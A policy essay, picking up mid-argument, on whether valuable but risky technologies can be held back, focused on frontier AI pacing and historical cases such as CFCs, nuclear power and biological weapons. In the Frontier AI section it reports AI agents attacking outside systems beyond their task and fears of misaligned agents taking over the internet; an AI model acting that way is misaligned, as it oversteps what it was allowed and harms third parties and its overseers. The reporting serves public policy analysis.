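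Norms probably explain more of the restraint on heritable editing. Many fertility laboratories could attempt it and some parents would pay, yet no one is known to have followed He Jiankui since his announcement eight years ago. Prison and professional disgrace are enough to deter most people when the likely reward is modest. The startups will test this restraint harder, because a safe method that also lowered the risk of common diseases or enhanced children's traits would have a far larger market than one for rare disorders.

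The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest evidence that returns matter more than norms. It used the same biology as the Asilomar scientists in the same years. The Soviet Union had helped found the treaty that banned such weapons, but its leaders expected a military advantage, and neither the treaty nor the example of the scientists at Asilomar stopped them.

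## Frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that the technology was improving too fast, but none of them stopped building it. The biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria lost a small benefit that was years away, whereas AI developers would lose money, military influence and national prestige that they have already begun to gain.

### What developers and governments stand to gain

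OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), by late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

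The same prospectus warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the amount invested, so the warning need not deter one who cares only about the return. A company worth $2 trillion could on paper pay for a fifth of a $10 trillion disaster, but its shares would probably collapse in the disaster.

The wider economy has also come to depend on AI. Capital spending by AI companies and their suppliers may reach as much as 2.5% of US GDP next year, or roughly $800 billion, according to a projection that Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, cites in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

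Military contracts bring in much less. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, under 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue the following April. But the department can put pressure on a company in other ways. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

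National standing is an explicit aim of US policy. The federal government's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), compares the contest to the space race. Anthropic uses similar language even though it favors slowing down. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they hold a substantial lead in computing power.

### The 2023 pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company,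 xAI, that July.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

This argument is reasonable for alignment research, but the letter also asked laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The laboratories could have begun that work with the models they had. Three years later, Amodei made outside evaluators the first step of his own plan.

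### Amodei's September essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

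Amodei's second reason is a security incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He points out that other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

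He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back.
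3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei answers the question he asked about 2023 by saying that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology. His claim about the value of waiting is that a year of study is now much more likely to expose or remove a danger than it was in 2023, though he does not estimate how much more likely.

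### Researchers' estimates of the risk

That September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged the risk from current models to be low.

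Broader groups give lower estimates of the risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong records of predicting world events gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Both groups answered before recent AI models existed.

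Carlsmith's threshold for a worthwhile year of delay is a cut in the risk of 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The table shows how much the disagreement matters by converting this threshold into the share of the total risk that a year of safety work would have to remove.

| Estimated risk | Share to remove at the low threshold | Share to remove at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
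| 0.38% | 26% | Impossible |

Someone who agrees with Hubinger can therefore favor a delay even if safety research is slow, while someone who agrees with the forecasters can do so only if that research is very productive, and should oppose the delay altogether at the high threshold.

### Rivals agree and shares fall

Within 24 hours of the essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing.

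Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. He also sees a shared, fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. That belief casts doubt on whether an indefinite pause would last, but not on whether a delay is possible.

AI shares fell that week, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to reduce companies' profits. A 1% fall in the share price of a $2 trillion company removes $20 billion from its market value, so an executive who calls for restraint can expect complaints from investors. The week's fall is poor evidence about whether a slowdown would be good for everyone else, because share prices leave out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to people who own no shares.

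### Replies from Washington

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the US House, rejected a moratorium on AI on September 15, saying the United States would lose its "edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. He dismissed the idea of an international regulator but supported independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

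Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the argument about China for months. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Bessent also refused to let the companies hand responsibility to the government, telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). AI developers would therefore get no liability shield like the nuclear industry's, though the judgment-proof problem would remain.

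By early October, Bessent was criticizing AI "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

### Replies from China

Chinese commentators mostly treated the American debate as a dispute about how to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that American companies were nervous about the rapid improvement of Chinese models. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. A foreign ministry spokesperson criticized "fear-mongering" and confrontation,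 and called for open, inclusive development.

The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese companies that he says train their models on the output of American ones. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that, under the plan, both countries would slow down and the United States would keep its lead. But the commentators mostly discussed American motives and left open whether China would accept a slowdown that both sides could verify.

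Governments have made some progress on communication. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on September 20 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Amodei has since credited the White House with establishing an incident hotline. Yet on October 2, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump had rejected such calls despite progress at the summit. The next day, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the administration still planned to propose such a system.

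In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the US and Chinese governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). It could stop one country from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack, but it does little to reassure either country that the other has slowed down.

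### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX. *'I hope it's voluntary'* (Stan, 2026) reports that hours before the meeting, Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

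- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

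The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may advance. A company that wanted to slow down would still have to worry that its rivals would not. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board, so rivals could not use them to check on each other. Companies outside the six, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, have promised nothing.

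As the leaders met, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report weakened the case for self-regulation. An outside auditor might have made such warnings harder to ignore, which is a point in the accord's favor. But the accord's promises are voluntary, so executives could ignore them too.

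David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

### Anthropic's delay and what it bought

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on how fast frontier AI advances. He wrote that pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that it will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

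Amodei also announced two measures that Anthropic had adopted without waiting for a law. The first was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Its main purpose was to protect the model's weights, the files needed to copy it, and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted it, and Amodei would extend it if necessary. Lotz reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei describes the second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in capabilities research, as an experiment.

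The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause, put both measures into its model of AI progress. According to Lifland, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company can keep improving its methods while the training run waits, then use them in the later run.

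The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, because it would repeat with each new model. The table gives the group's median estimates of how long different waits would delay two milestones.

| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
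| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In its estimates for the longer wait, the group assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of the figures are highly uncertain and depend on how much the group assumes AI speeds up research.

They also measure only delay. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment, and that work may have made its next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive only slightly later. But two or three days give the world very little extra time to write laws or negotiate with China.

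Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposed law but would prefer an immediate pause and an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thinks an American slowdown alone cannot make the risk very small, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

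### "We would lose to China"

In American policy, the innovation objection is mainly a claim about China. Johnson and Bessent argue that a rival would develop the technology anyway.

The strength of this objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That gap does not convert directly into time, but if the lead is six months and China keeps its pace, a delay of two or three days would use up less than 2% of the lead, and a two-month delay about a third. A pause of several years would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or lost access to the chips it needs. The objection is therefore weak against Anthropic's measures but strong against a long pause by the United States alone.

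Johnson's position is also inconsistent. He told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but if a moratorium would hand China the lead, so would a slowdown of the same length that the same companies chose themselves.

Taken literally, Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China led in AI would justify any risk of an AI catastrophe to prevent any chance of a Chinese lead. A serious comparison would need to estimate how much harm a Chinese lead would do and how much racing raises the chance of a disaster that would also kill Americans.

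### "State laws will stifle startups"

Another version of the objection is that complying with many sets of rules is costly. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Trump argued in the order that having 50 sets of state rules makes compliance harder, particularly for startups.

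The White House (2026) later proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which would have Congress override many state laws. Congress has not enacted it.

The complaint is plausible for laws like Colorado's 2024 AI act, which covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending and so affects many ordinary businesses. It is much weaker for laws about catastrophic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its main duties, such as publishing a safety plan, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so most of the law wouldn't apply to a startup until it became one of the largest AI companies in the world. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In April 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 18 minutes.

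A single federal standard could address the complaint about a patchwork of state laws without giving up safety rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed such a standard, under the name "reverse federalism", that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Blocking state laws before Congress has passed a replacement would leave frontier companies with fewer rules rather than uniform ones. The threat of lawsuits also leaves companies unsure which state laws will survive.

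Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening companies' existing liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the liability Amodei describes is a negligence rule, not strict liability.

### "Companies can police themselves"

Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). That preference is close to Thierer's permissionless innovation.

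Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial case for self-regulation at the White House, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." This argument holds for faults that hurt a customer, such as a model leaking a bank's data, but not for a catastrophe that would mostly harm bystanders.

The companies have also said that they find it hard to slow down alone. Johnson told them that they are free to do so, but that does not make it easier.

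### "Delay costs lives"

Amodei makes this argument more strongly than the politicians do, although he favors slowing down. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 170,000 people die each day, so if AI ended all deaths the moment it arrived, a delay of two to three days would lead to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths. That is at most about 0.006% of the world's population, so the delay would save more lives than were lost to it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's six weeks of extra work will do so, but the reduction needed is small. A delay of several years would lead to hundreds of times more deaths, and the case for it would depend much more on how fast safety research can progress.

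### The proposal for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

Supporters of a ban can point out that the companies' leaders describe the danger as potentially catastrophic and admit that competition pushes them to continue. A law would bind all the American companies, so none would have to trust the others to slow down. Those companies are a few months apart at most, so the race among them is at least as close as the one with China. Under a ban, officials would also not have to judge whether each new model is safe enough, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

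Opponents object that an American law cannot bind China and would delay or prevent the benefits Amodei describes. It is also hard to decide which AI the law should cover. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. If so, it would take away existing benefits to prevent a danger that comes mainly from future models. But a law that covered only superintelligence might take effect too late.

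In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also opposes letting AI build its successors without human involvement, so the two now disagree more about the remedy than the danger. Amodei would limit self-improvement with a waiting period that a government agency could lengthen. The agency would have to decide which models are significantly more capable than earlier ones. Under a ban, officials would have to decide which uses of AI in research count as self-improvement, and companies have used AI for routine programming for years.

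### Suspicions of self-interest

Some critics doubt that companies should have any say over the pace of AI development. Dave Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to sell shares, had told investors to expect a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just completed two profitable quarters in a row. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that even a sincere executive should not have so much power over the decision.

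A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would favor the leader, as would rules that new competitors could not afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

Other evidence is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic called for a slowdown shortly before it sold shares to the public, when a fall in AI stocks could have cost it a great deal. It delayed a training run, and Amodei asks for outside evaluators inside his company and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, says the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

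People also cannot tell from a company's motives whether the danger is real. Karpf and Ma Jihua both distrust the companies, but Karpf concludes that the public should regulate them, while Ma dismisses the slowdown as a way to put pressure on China. Two more useful tests of a company's proposal are whether it would limit the company as much as its rivals and whether somebody outside the industry could enforce it. Anthropic's 14-day wait fails the second test because the company can end the experiment whenever it likes. A legally required waiting period, checked by inspectors, could pass both.

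## Technologies that were held back

Many people in the AI industry believe that somebody will eventually build every technology that is possible. Past cases can test a version of this belief, that nobody can restrain a valuable technology. Two research projects have collected examples of technologies that people apparently could have pursued but did not.

### Two collections of cases

Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI, but he calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more analysis. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include radioactive "death dust" weapons, an early Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered.

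The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then pick a promising one and answer a fixed set of questions about it. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials for vaccines. It also lists many cases not yet investigated, including ozone-depleting chemicals.

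### Restraint or a bad investment

One objection to Maas's list is that many of the technologies on it were unprofitable or did not work. It includes Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. A 1963 test succeeded, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas also suggests that electric cars declined in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but short range and slow charging explain the decline at least as well.

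Maas answers that people also make the opposite mistake of overlooking restraint. When a government gives up a technology because of its dangers, later observers may assume it never would have worked. Unbuilt technologies also leave few records, so historians may not know about them.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is who would have received the money, because a technology that would enrich the world but nobody in particular is easy to give up. The total value at stake runs from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions, but the temptation for any one actor may have been closer to $10 billion.

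### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that sunlight would break them apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it emerges from the reaction unchanged. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

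CFC producers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required them to halve CFC production by 1998, according to the trade publication ACHR News. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and says later developments, in which business played a key role, made it effective. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, limited trade with countries outside the treaty, and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

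Giving up CFCs meant losing little return. DuPont, the largest producer, had a quarter of the world market, according to Dialogue Earth, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, according to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026). Some users needed no new chemical. C2ES (2015), a US climate policy group, reports that different methods, recycling and lower emissions have replaced up to 85% of ozone-depleting substances.

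The treaty to phase out CFCs also did not have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a phase-out would cost Americans about $21 billion. It put their benefits, mostly from avoided deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and $1.4 trillion if none did.

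Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around mid-century, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Weather made this year's ozone loss worse, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, says the long-term recovery is still on track. Cheating is also hard to hide. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that someone was emitting a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

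The same treaty worked more slowly where substitutes were worse. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, by 2005, but American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions for about another decade.

### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed the effect, lowering the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

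Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A large country doing this alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the worldwide benefit, and would take the blame for any drought that followed. Critics fear shifts in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer and conflict over who sets the temperature. They also worry that governments would make less effort to cut emissions. If spraying stopped suddenly after decades, the warming it had masked would return within a few years.

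Scientists at first held solar geoengineering back by treating it as taboo. Only one or two papers a year appeared before 2006, when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued for research. By 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Campaigners then stopped the outdoor experiments. British researchers canceled a test in 2012 after protests and a dispute over a patent. In 2021 Harvard researchers suspended a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, even though the flight would not have released any particles. The researchers later abandoned the project.

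Solar geoengineering is only partly a case of restraint, because nobody has the aircraft or the evidence to begin safely. But the evidence is missing partly because opponents blocked research on the grounds that the technology is unproven. Small experiments could settle questions about how particles form and spread, but they could not show how years of spraying would change rainfall across a continent. Some of the danger would therefore become clear only through use.

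Restraint on geoengineering is now weakening. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap, 2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Iceland in October 2026 to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had urged governments to stop paying for such research, as part of a proposed international pact against using solar geoengineering. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly appear to want a strategic edge from the technology.

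Opponents of geoengineering still have support from some legal scholars. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers at the university think international law weighs against using geoengineering. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) features a researcher who says a lone actor is unlikely to take control of the climate. That makes the unilateralist's curse less of a worry with geoengineering than with gene editing.

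### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest evidence that countries can give up a valuable technology, because it was already working when they did so. They may have restrained it too much.

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government that favored nuclear power put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion. Germany decided on its final phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed its last reactors in April 2023. France, meanwhile, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants.

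AI Impacts cites estimates by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of what it cost Germany each year to close about half its reactors:

- $1.6 billion in extra operating costs
- $1.8 billion in climate damage
- 1,100 early deaths from air pollution

The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year. Even without counting the deaths, the costs were 17 times the benefit.

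That result depends on the chance of an accident. Suppose an accident would cost $200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, including cleanup and dismantling the plant. Closing the reactors would then be worth $3.4 billion a year only if their combined chance of an accident was at least 1.7% a year. The world has had two accidents that contaminated large areas, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the combined chance for eight reactors is about 0.08% a year. Even if an accident in Germany cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the closures would still look like a mistake.

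The restraint on nuclear power in the United States came mainly from safety rules that grew stricter, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply 56% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%.

AI Impacts estimates the loss by assuming that nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal under different rules. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, it would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money and about 2,000 lives.

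The figure for coal deaths is out of date. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that soot from coal plants killed about 43,000 older Americans a year from 1999 to 2007 but only about 1,600 in 2020, after plants had closed or installed filters. Holding back nuclear power therefore probably did far more harm in past decades than it does now.

Regulation may explain only part of the loss. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, and high interest rates hurt projects that take years to build. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power never got much cheaper, while solar power and batteries improved enormously. But South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so high costs are not inherent in the technology. AI Impacts adds that building fewer plants gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

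### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, they give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see how many in each group catch the disease naturally. NIHR Imperial BRC's *The power of Human Challenge studies in tackling infectious disease* (2024) traces the practice to Edward Jenner, who gave a boy cowpox in 1796 and then exposed him to smallpox.

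Abuses turned people against challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect participants. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, for example, doctors infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook school in New York. In 1974 Congress passed a law that led to today's institutional review boards, which decide whether research on people is ethical. Challenge trials continue, but PharmaVoice reports that only about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious disease trials.

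During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for such trials. The first one began in Britain in March 2021, after regulators had already approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, and gives two figures for the American lives this would have saved:

- Spreading the pandemic's deaths evenly over 25 months, and assuming that it would have ended two months sooner, gives 90,000 to 110,000.
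- Comparing monthly deaths before and after vaccines became widely available gives about 20,000.

The United States would also have avoided $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion in losses, by the first method. Both estimates assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But producing the virus to medical standards and finding a safe dose takes at least eight months. If researchers had started in mid-January, when the virus's genome was published, they would have been ready in mid-September at the earliest and had results in mid-November. The ordinary trials reported at about that time, so the saving could have been zero. Regulators would still have needed safety data from thousands of people, and factories would have needed time to produce the doses. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023)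 describes the debate in its subtitle as "facts versus fantasy".

Preparing for the trials early would still have been worthwhile. Healthy people in their twenties had roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from COVID-19, so infecting 100 of them would have caused 0.01 expected deaths. If the trial had even a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives, it would have saved 200 on average. A death might also have damaged trust in vaccines, but that damage would have had to cause a great many more deaths to outweigh the expected benefit.

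Pfizer and Moderna could probably have earned billions of dollars more by releasing their COVID-19 vaccines earlier, but review boards do not share in such profits and, like other regulators, get more blame for harm than credit for success. Separating approval from profit can stop a company from risking other people's lives, but it can also prevent risks worth taking.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons instead.

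The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons program. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the program, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

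The treaty has no inspectors, and a factory that grows germs for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. American officials suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk but could not prove it. So a country that obeyed the ban could not be sure that others did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* still counts it as one of the strongest bans, since no country openly has a biological weapons program. The ban probably made the weapons less common, but it did not stop a government that wanted them badly enough to cheat.

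### The cases compared

The table adds the three main cases, with heritable editing representing gene editing. "Reversible" refers to whether the harm could be undone if the technology goes ahead and proves dangerous.

| Case and outcome | Returns | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Substitutes | Evidence of harm before the decision | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals: almost entirely phased out | Modest, concentrated in a few firms | A few large producers | High, since air samples reveal emissions | Good for most uses | Strong | Yes, over decades |
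| Solar geoengineering: not deployed | Huge, spread across the world | A few large countries | High for large-scale use | Emission cuts, at greater cost | Mostly models and volcanoes | Partly, but a sudden stop is dangerous |
| Nuclear power: restricted in some countries | Large, spread across the public | Dozens of countries | High | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | A few severe accidents | Partly, since contamination lasts decades |
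| Challenge trials: rare | Potentially huge in a pandemic, mostly public | Many research centers | High, since boards review them | Ordinary trials, usually slower | Past abuses and deaths | No for a death, but few people are at risk |
| Biological weapons: banned, with one major secret breach | Military, of disputed value | Many countries | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Wartime use and accidents | No, if an epidemic spreads |
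| Nuclear weapons: built, then limited | Very large, concentrated in governments | One country in 1945, nine now | High for tests, lower for design | Allies' protection for some countries | Strong by the time of the hydrogen bomb | No, after a nuclear war |
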